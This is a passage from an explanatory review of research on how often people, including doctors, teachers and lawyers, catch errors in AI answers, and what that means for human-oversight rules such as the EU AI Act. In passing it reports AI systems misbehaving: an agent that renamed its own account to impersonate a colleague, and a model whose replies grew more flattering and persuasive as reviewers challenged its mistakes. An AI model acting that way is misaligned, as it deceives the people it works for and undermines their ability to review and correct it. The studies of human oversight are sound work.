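Two further studies instead gave everyone access to the chatbot except on one randomly chosen problem, which measured how well people did alone. The second study had 485 participants, most of them online, and gave about half of them only 30 seconds per problem. The third had 450 online participants. About half of them received $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after each problem whether they had got it right.

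| Study and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy without chatbot | Accuracy with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | about 51% |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 63.3% |

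The time limit made people less accurate with and without the chatbot, but it did not clearly change how well they told the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They were not good at this even with unlimited time.

The bonus and feedback raised the share of wrong answers people caught from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both the bonus and the feedback, the study can't show which one caused the improvement. The difference matters in everyday use because an employer could reward accuracy, but hardly any chatbot user learns within seconds that an answer was wrong.

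People with the bonus and feedback also became much better at solving the problems alone, but wrong answers from the chatbot lowered their accuracy at least as much as in the group with neither. Their accuracy was 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, almost 19 points below what they managed without it. In the other group, the gap was about 12 points. Each person solved only one problem unaided, so the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The last row of the table also shows that the chatbot no longer improved overall accuracy, because it was wrong half the time and these motivated people got most problems right without it.

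People who reject a wrong answer don't always find the right one. Across all the studies, including a small online repeat of the first, when participants asked the AI and got a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer the remaining 7.1%.

People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong answers. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test, were less likely to. In the first study, the odds of following a wrong answer fell by about three quarters with each standard deviation increase in test score. That is a large difference for a group recruited through one university laboratory, though it may be partly because higher scorers find the problems easier.

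### Film trivia and "I don't know"

The reasoning problems all had answers that people could work out. When people don't know the answer to a question of fact, they can say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether they still do when an AI answer is available, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five online experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* (white and red).

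The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The AI answers came from Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments showed one of three recorded answers to each question. The recorded answers about the uniform were blue, yellow with black trim, and white with dark blue trim. According to the paper's answer key, at least 16 of the 18 recorded answers were wrong.

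This is weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong about films. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six questions in July 2026, and the models were often right on five of them. All three got the other question wrong, which was about the car a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

Without AI, the 314 participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions. With AI available, they declined 6%. In the replication, which had 310 participants and used the recorded answers, the figure fell from 44% to 3%.

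The other three experiments, with just over 800 participants each, also recorded how many answers were right. Each cell in the table shows the figure for people without AI, then the figure for people with it. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares, and the figures are rounded.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
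| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 41% → 88% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

Across the three experiments, accuracy among unpaid participants was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

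In Study 4, the AI answer appeared next to every question without anyone asking for it, much as an AI Overview does. Among unpaid participants, the share of wrong answers rose by 53 percentage points. About 33 of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. The other 20 came from people who would otherwise have answered correctly, so on about one question in five, the AI answer replaced something they knew or could have guessed.

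The paper doesn't report how often people copied the AI's answer, so it gives no catch rate, but the scores allow a rough check. Someone who copied every answer in Study 4 would have got about 6% right, or 11% if the coders accepted "white with dark blue trim". The unpaid participants got 7% right, as one would expect if nearly all of them copied nearly every answer. This comparison is approximate because the marking was lenient. On the car question, for example, "a car" counted as correct, so a person who shortened the AI's false "Fiat 500" to "a car" would have scored a point.

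### What paying for accuracy changed

In the paid groups, participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In Study 4, paid participants without AI answered 61% of the questions and got 45% of those right. Those with AI answered 93% and got only 15% of those right. Over six questions, the average loss was about 4 cents without AI and 39 cents with it. The basic payment for taking part was £0.30.

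Pay improved accuracy among people with AI, from 10% to 17% in Study 2, from 11% to 16% in Study 3 and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. In Studies 2 and 3, participants had to request the AI's answer, and those who were paid requested it less often. In Study 3, paid participants requested it for an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 among unpaid participants. In Study 4, everyone saw the AI's answer, so the improvement must have come from people disregarding it.

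Some participants may have looked the film up. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they consulted other sources. But if pay had led many people to search, we would expect accuracy to rise in the groups without AI too. It rose in Study 2, but not in Studies 3 and 4.

Pay had less effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know". It made no clear difference in Study 2, where the instructions explained the payment rule only once. In Studies 3 and 4, a reminder appeared with every question, and the share of questions that people with AI declined rose by about six percentage points. None of the three experiments showed any sign that AI weakened the effect of pay on declining, although the researchers had predicted it would.

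Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this collapse in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right about film trivia three times out of four, which would fit the average confidence of 76, should answer even with a 10-cent penalty for errors. On this view, people misjudged the chatbot's reliability and then acted reasonably on that misjudgement. The paper's own interpretation is that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Deciding between the two would require knowing whether people with AI answer at levels of confidence at which people without it would decline, but the paper compares only average confidence.

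If people overestimate the chatbot, they need better information about when it fails, but that information may not be enough if their threshold for accepting an answer has dropped.

### Small and large falsehoods

Some wrong answers are easier to spot than others. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write three answers to each of 54 general questions: a genuine one, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. One question was what colour the sun is when seen from space. The genuine answer was white. The answer with the minor hallucination said pale violet, and the one with the major hallucination said neon green and claimed that space agencies closely guarded this secret.

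In January 2024, 419 people in the United States each rated the accuracy of 18 answers on a five-point scale. They saw six answers of each kind, so two thirds were false. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor hallucinations detected | 25.3% | 31.8% |
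| Major hallucinations detected | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Average rating of genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |

Without the warning, people missed three quarters of the minor falsehoods and about half of the absurd ones. The paper describes this as at or below chance, but a five-point scale has no obvious chance level. The difference between the two rates is more informative, and it supports the view that people are more likely to miss plausible errors.

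The warning helped by 6.5 points for minor hallucinations and 9 points for major ones, and it did not lower the ratings of genuine answers. But the conditions suited a warning unusually well, because most of the answers were false and the participants' whole task was to judge them. A warning is likely to help less when it applies to hundreds of mostly correct answers. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects in the studies they reviewed.

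Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer before they rated it. The warning led them to dislike more of the hallucinations, but it had no significant effect on liking or sharing. They shared 15.1% of the genuine answers, 12.3% of the minor hallucinations and 11.4% of the major ones. A person who doubts an answer may still share it, perhaps because it is amusing, and the next reader has to catch the error.

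Nahar's team used the same scale and newer models in a later experiment, in which some people saw search results. Those who saw none rated genuine answers the same as people who saw no warning in the earlier experiment, but they rated both kinds of hallucination about 0.4 points higher. Newer models may write more convincing falsehoods, but this is only weak evidence because the participants and the instructions to the models also differed.

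### Why people accept wrong answers

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people accept wrong answers. A fluent answer may sound true, and having any answer may make people feel knowledgeable. Checking also takes effort, and people may not know enough to notice a mistake. The experiments test some of these explanations much better than others.

Lack of knowledge is the easiest explanation to test, because a group without AI shows what people would have answered on their own. It explains why people accept some wrong answers, but not why people with AI got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it. This happened with both the reasoning problems and the film questions.

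The evidence that people accept wrong answers mainly to save effort is mixed. Rewarding accuracy reduced acceptance in both sets of experiments, as this explanation predicts, but people still accepted most wrong answers. Time pressure should increase acceptance, but in Shaw and Nave's second study people followed about as many wrong answers with a time limit as without one. When the researchers pooled all their studies, they found more acceptance under time pressure. The effort of asking the AI seems to matter little, since unpaid participants stopped saying "I don't know" to about the same extent when they had to request its answer as when it simply appeared.

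Access to AI clearly raised confidence in both sets of experiments. This doesn't show that confidence causes acceptance, because the researchers measured confidence but did not vary it. People may feel confident because they have already accepted the answer. In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants' confidence ratings for each problem were about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Overall, though, an extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a right answer. Feeling certain after reading an AI answer is therefore a weak sign of being right.

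Researchers most often explain why people accept wrong answers by pointing to the fluency of AI text, but they have tested this explanation the least. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative, and Marcoccia and colleagues offer a similar account. But all the AI answers in their experiments were fluent. To isolate the effect of fluency, a researcher would have to show people the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy wording. Nahar's team varied both the tone and the claims. Their answer about the neon green sun is more sensational in tone and less believable than the one about the violet sun.

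Another possibility is that people don't ask themselves whether an answer is true. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom question what a cooperative speaker tells them unless something prompts them to. If so, an experiment that asks for accuracy ratings gives participants a prompt that ordinary users don't get, and ordinary users may catch fewer errors than the 25% or 48% that participants caught.

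### Objections to planted errors

In these experiments, about half, two thirds and roughly nine tenths of the answers were wrong, respectively. The share is usually much lower outside the laboratory. Oumi, for example, put it at 9% for AI Overviews on hard questions. The experiments therefore greatly exaggerate error uptake, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, uptake is 40% when half the answers are wrong but only about 7% when 9% are.

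The catch rate doesn't depend on the error rate as directly, but it could still change with it. People might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because they have fewer chances to become suspicious. In the search experiment with the wrong cargo figure, for instance, the error came after four mostly accurate rounds, and nobody who received it caught it. But participants in the rigged-chatbot study, who got no feedback, did not lose confidence as the errors mounted, so they may hardly have noticed how frequent the errors were.

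A low error rate also makes rejection less useful. Suppose that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and that people reject wrong and right answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first study. They would reject about 20 of the wrong answers and 66 of the right ones, so about three quarters of the rejected answers would be right. When people are this poor at telling wrong answers from right ones, accepting nearly everything from a mostly accurate chatbot may be the better policy.

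A second objection is that little was at stake. A dime or two gives people little reason to think hard, and a wrong answer about a film harmed nobody. Both sets of experiments with bonuses partly address this objection, since people rejected more wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy. The results don't show how people would behave if an error could make them lose their job or damage their health. Larger stakes might lead people to reject more wrong answers, but only if they suspect that an answer may be wrong.

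Shaw and Nave also told their online participants not to use outside help, which limited how they could check answers. They could still check the bat-and-ball answer with a simple sum. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and together they cost $1.20. But a person who hasn't seen the film can't check the answers to the film questions without looking them up. In the search experiments described earlier, participants could consult other pages, and some still accepted errors. Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip. The researchers logged what participants did on screen. Those who took in the most misinformation often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the first reading of the task. Some accepted false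 information even after hesitating over it.

The most serious gap is that participants without AI had no adviser at all, so the results show what a wrong answer does, but not whether it does more harm because it comes from an AI. A confident friend or a fan page saying that the uniform was yellow might mislead just as many people. Marcoccia and colleagues point to earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. That comparison is weak, because people can move part of the way only if they start with an estimate of their own, and someone who has no idea what colour the uniform was doesn't have one. A better test would show the same wrong text to everyone and vary only whether it appears to come from a chatbot, a person or a website.

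Blanchard and colleagues make a similar criticism of the wider literature. They focus mainly on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as a hospital's symptom checker, and conclude that researchers have yet to show whether these chatbots make people less careful than ordinary search or other sources do. Few studies look at these chatbots in real use, and none of the 18 experiments in their table varied the subject of the questions to test whether people are more careful about some subjects, such as medicines, than others, such as opening hours. Users might also trust a company's own chatbot more than an anonymous one in an experiment, particularly if the company advertises it as reliable.

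One trial in their review meets two of the objections. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever sources they normally would. The researchers planted no errors. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. They did no better than people using their usual sources, who are a fairer comparison than people with no help. The trial doesn't show how often people catch wrong answers, though, because most of the failures seem to have arisen in the conversation between person and model. Some people may not have got the right condition out of the model, and others may have got it and chosen another.

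## Review by professionals

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the subject and little to lose, whereas a doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis knows the subject and is responsible for the result. In the earlier formula, expertise should raise d0 and d1, the chances of detecting an error without and with verification, since an expert can often see that a dose is too high before looking it up. Responsibility should raise v, the chance that the person verifies the answer. Most of the evidence on whether expertise and responsibility have these effects comes from medicine.

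### Trained doctors and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and gave the other half unaltered ones. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

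Physicians given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. They ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the errors' effect on the three flawed ones. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the flawed cases would be about 29 points, and these physicians would have been right about 62% of the time on those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI's advice, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

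It is hard to tell how much of this gap is harm from the wrong recommendations, because both groups used GPT-4o. The gap also includes the loss of help from correct recommendations. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis without AI adds to the gap even if the planted error changed nothing. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so the 20 hours of training may have helped even though it did not make physicians immune to the AI's errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, found that cues about the AI's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points, so physicians without the cues were still doing worse than they could.

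Experience gives professionals some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which established its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

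| Radiologists | Accuracy otherwise | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the system's rating was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many images right as the beginners, but still got more than half wrong. The study did not involve an LLM, and a rating alone gives a reader less to dispute than a written diagnosis does.

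### What doctors keep and what they give up

To tell whether an AI's answer harmed doctors' judgment or only failed to help, a study has to record what they think before they see that answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a system built on the open model Llama 4 Scout that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

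Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 doctors got worse. The paper's figures imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Doctors who had the right answer kept it against CORA's wrong one 64.6% of the time, which is a good deal better than the volunteers managed with the rigged chatbot. But the fourth row matters as much. When the doctor didn't already know the answer, a wrong recommendation never led them to find it. Over all 92 of CORA's wrong answers, the doctors were right 52% of the time before they saw them and 34% afterwards. (Some may have rejected CORA's answer and stayed with a different wrong one, so the catch rate in the strict sense could be above 34%.)

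The table also shows that the doctors would have scored higher on these questions by copying all of CORA's answers. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors were right in 31 cases that CORA got wrong, but wrong in 67 that it got right.

I wouldn't conclude from this that doctors should be removed from the process, and neither do the researchers. An exam question contains everything the examiner thought relevant, but a doctor in a clinic may know things that nobody has entered into the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that such contextual information improved radiologists' performance, whereas AI predictions did not improve it on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information, although the same ambiguous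 shadow can mislead both a radiologist and an AI.

Experts sometimes follow AI advice too readily and sometimes not readily enough. Both are what one would expect from people who have trouble telling which advice is wrong.

Chanda and colleagues found that doctors with the right answer were less likely to keep it when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong one. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 where they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer. Relying on the citations is sensible on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others, but it fails when a wrong answer comes with a plausible source. However, the doctors judged the citations themselves, so some may have read a citation generously because CORA's answer had already persuaded them.

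These doctors also had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians resist an AI's explanations better than lay people do, but they defer noticeably more when they see the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. The AI's suggestion may well come first in ordinary work, in which case the 64.6% could be too high.

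### Errors of omission in notes and treatment plans

A missing detail is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong diagnosis, which can be compared with the patient's symptoms. Axios describes a Yale School of Medicine study, published in June 2026, in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI-generated drafts. The quality of the notes generally held up, but the AI drafts often left out important details, including how long a symptom had lasted. Probably because of these omissions, the students' scores fell for the chief complaint, which is the patient's main reason for coming.

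The result is reassuring about students who have already written a decent note. But many clinics use the AI's note as the first draft, so the doctor has no earlier version to check it against for omissions.

Omissions were also common in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which replayed real hospital admissions stage by stage, had AI systems decide what to do at each stage, and asked clinicians to rate a sample of the decisions. In the cardiology cases from a Chinese hospital, the most common type of failure was omitting a time-critical action, at 42.0%. Of the runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis, all of which a doctor reviewing only the diagnosis would approve, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 35.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose final diagnosis was acceptable 91.6% of the time.

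There is little data on catch rates in actual use. Chen and colleagues cite one real-world deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation, so clinicians caught at most 42%. That is in the same range as the laboratory results, though one deployment can't establish a general rate.

### Teachers and a mark of five out of ten

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether professionals treat an error differently when they think a machine made it. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and randomly told each one that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right and the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, one answer was right and the work deserved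 2. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were right, so teachers only had to count them. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| | Labelled as a colleague's mark | Labelled as an AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off |
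| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off |

In the harsh case, the AI label made teachers correct less. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% reduction, based on an estimate of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. The unadjusted difference in averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. In the lenient case, the label made no detectable difference.

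Under either label, teachers removed only about half of the harsh error and well under half of the lenient one, even though the right answers were marked in front of them. Some of the remaining error will be due to inattention, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity per completed survey and no real student would receive the mark. But teachers also said in their comments that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account when they grade, so a teacher who gives 4 for work worth 2 may be doing so on purpose.

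The effect of the AI label in the harsh case appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those confident with technology. Among the others it was small and could have been due to chance. If this holds up, the teachers a school would most naturally put in charge of an AI marking system are not the best at checking it. But some of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers advise caution.

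The paper's explanation is weaker than its main result. It argues that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they credited the AI with more ability. But in both versions, teachers rated the human marker's ability higher than the AI's, and they gave these ratings only after they had given their mark.

### Supervising a coding agent

Programmers now often supervise an AI agent that works through dozens of steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. The reviewer then has to find an error in a long record of actions, which is hard. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The typical error entered 18% of the way into the run, and its visible symptom appeared after a further two thirds of the run. They also cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which errors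 likewise occurred early and symptoms appeared late.

In one example, an agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is stored. It renames its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding him, sends the question to somebody else and waits for 81 turns. A supervisor who checked only at the end would see an agent waiting for a reply.

In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A human supervisor could in principle have noticed the evidence, but the study had no human supervisors, so it doesn't show whether one would have. An LLM did the annotation, and most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, not to write software.

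Programmers can at least run AI-written code, but if it does the wrong thing without raising an error, they have to find the mistake by reading the code.

### When reviewers disagree about what is wrong

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which answers are wrong. In the trials, the researchers knew because they had planted the errors. In practice, reviewers can look at the same output and disagree about whether it is wrong.

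In a pilot, Chen and colleagues had ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rate the same 50 AI decisions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and C is the share that would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The annotators reached only 0.16 on whether a decision could do moderate or severe harm.

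The rate of agreement implied by a kappa of 0.16 depends on how common each verdict is. If annotators call half of the decisions harmful, two of them would agree on 50% of decisions by chance, and a kappa of 0.16 means they agree on 58%. If they call 80% harmful, chance agreement is 68% and actual agreement is 73%. The pilot consisted of decisions that the audit had already classed as errors, so there were few clearly good decisions to agree on, which makes a low kappa more likely. Even so, two reviewers who disagree on at least a quarter of cases are a poor basis for a rule that somebody must catch the errors.

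Other medical studies also found that reviewers disagree about errors. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI tool in real clinics, two physicians' agreement on whether an error was present was only "fair". In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists corrected AI-written reports. Of the 369 sentences with a correction, 295 were each flagged by only one reviewer. For one report, one radiologist found a critical error, another found a trivial omission, and the third found nothing to change.

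The X-ray counts don't show whether the radiologists missed errors or applied different standards. If every flag marked a real error and the three radiologists each found errors independently, each would have found only about one in five. But they may have noticed much the same things and disagreed about which were worth changing. Agreement was slightly lower still on the original reports, so the disagreement isn't specific to AI text.

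How much reviewers agree depends on the kind of error. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a panel of 12 people, including qualified doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, judged whether planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two panel members rated each item, and both always said that a wrong dose would. Ratings of fabricated evidence were evenly split, and the two raters agreed on only two of nine items. The disagreement is understandable, because a made-up reference behind a correct recommendation may not harm the patient, but a reviewer who thinks fabricated evidence doesn't matter will have little reason to remove it.

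### Court filings and a refunded report

Made-up references matter in legal work, and the best-known failures of professional review come from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions about filings with AI-fabricated material. It held several hundred decisions by late 2025. Consultants have had the same problem. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after an academic noticed references to works that don't exist.

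Cases like these prove that review can fail even when the reviewer's name and fee depend on it. They don't show how often it fails. A lawyer who finds a fabricated case in a draft deletes it, and nobody hears of it. The number of public cases is roughly

N · e · (1 − k) · s

where e and k are the error rate and catch rate as before, N is the number of AI answers that professionals use, and s is the chance that somebody outside later finds the error and makes it public. Suppose that s is 100% and there are 500 public cases. They could be what is left of 1,000 errors with a catch rate of 50%, or of 50,000 errors with a catch rate of 99%. For the same reason, a rising count need not mean that lawyers have become more careless. More of them may be using AI, or more judges may be looking.

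Comparisons between professions have the same difficulty. In court, an opponent has a strong reason to look up each citation, so s is unusually high. Few people check the footnotes in a consultant's report, and even fewer check those in an internal memo.

Axios mentions two cases from journalism. A reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing AI-invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent, and the New York Times found several confabulated or misattributed quotations in a book on how AI reshapes reality. Both writers presumably knew more about hallucinations than most of their readers.

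A reviewer who suspects an error can still fail to act on that suspicion. Axios describes a Harvard study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to expose mistakes in AI output. The more they pushed back, the more persuasive tactics the model's replies used, including flattery. Axios doesn't report how often the consultants gave in.

### What the rules assume

European law relies on human review in at least two places. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to disregard or override its output. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that mark students' work. Courts and the profession's own rules govern a lawyer's use of an ordinary chatbot to draft a filing, which is not on the list.

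Article 14 is not yet binding. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The trials suggest that these conditions are not enough. The physicians in Pakistan had learned about the weaknesses of LLMs and were free to ignore the advice, but the flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. The Greek teachers could override the mark with a keystroke and had the right answers beside it. But the Act doesn't assume that reviewers catch every error, and a reviewer who stops even a third of the harmful ones is worth having if they don't also change too many right answers to wrong ones. In the dermatology study, reviewers did change too many, and the power to override doesn't prevent that.

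Rejecting an answer is also often not enough to correct an AI system that carries on working afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested what the systems in their audit did after a first error. The systems fixed the error in 24.8% of cases when told only that the decision was not accepted, and in 73.6% when told what was wrong, what to do instead and why. But a new and potentially unsafe problem followed 30.2% of these fuller corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections, so reviewers still have to check the system's work after giving a good correction.

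When AI is used to identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But two people who see the same wrong suggestion may well make the same mistake, as most of the radiologists did with the mammograms.

Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI generated it. They are exempt if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule applies from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable.

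The exemption sets no standard for the review. The publisher is exempt whether an editor reads the text through for style or looks up every quotation, and readers of an unlabelled article can't tell which kind of review it had. One of the researchers behind the study of Greek teachers told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". The exemption is still defensible, because the label concerns where a text came from, not whether it is true, and a publisher with editorial responsibility gives readers somebody to complain to.

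## Whether explanations, sources and a second AI help reviewers

The Greek teachers had the right answers beside the exercise and still left much of the error in the mark uncorrected. Most people who review AI answers have far less information to check them against. Developers try to help them by providing explanations that give reasons for an answer, sources to compare it with, and critiques in which an AI lists possible mistakes.

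These aids could make errors easier to find, because confirming an error is usually easier than discovering it. A programmer might read 200 lines of code for an hour without noticing that the program fails on an empty list. Once someone points this out, a one-minute test can confirm it. In terms of the earlier formulas, an aid could reduce K, the effort a check takes, and raise d1, the chance that a check reveals an error.

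But an aid can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it tends to look different in the two cases. Let s1 be the chance that the aid supports an answer that is right, and s0 the chance that it supports an answer that is wrong. When the aid supports the answer, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the answer is right = odds before seeing the aid × s1/s0

Suppose that 90% of answers are right, so the odds are 9 to 1. If a model can write a convincing justification for any answer, s1 and s0 are equal, and a reader who sees the justification should be exactly as confident as before. Now suppose that a passage from a source supports 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. A supportive passage then raises the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. A passage that doesn't support the answer lowers its chance of being right to about 56%, which is a good reason to look further. (These figures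 are invented.)

### Critiques that find more flaws

Two early OpenAI studies tested AI-written critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. One question asked for the setting of a story that ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The answer described a medieval kingdom, and a model wrote in its critique that the answer should mention the video game setting. A reader who had missed this could confirm it by finding the word "Minecraft" in the text.

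Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than reviewers who worked alone. They also found the intended flaws 50% more often in the summaries that people had deliberately written to be misleading for the study.

The critiques seem to have replaced some of the reviewers' own work. For every ten flaws that unaided reviewers found, aided reviewers found about 15, of which about ten came from the model and only five from the reviewers themselves. Aided reviewers may have left out flaws that the model had already listed, or they may have searched less.

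The model had to critique every summary, even a perfect one, which made false alarms unavoidable. Saunders and colleagues also trained it to estimate whether an answer had any flaw and whether a given critique was valid, and these estimates could be used to filter critiques. But the models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at describing the flaws, so a critique may leave out problems that the model could in some sense detect.

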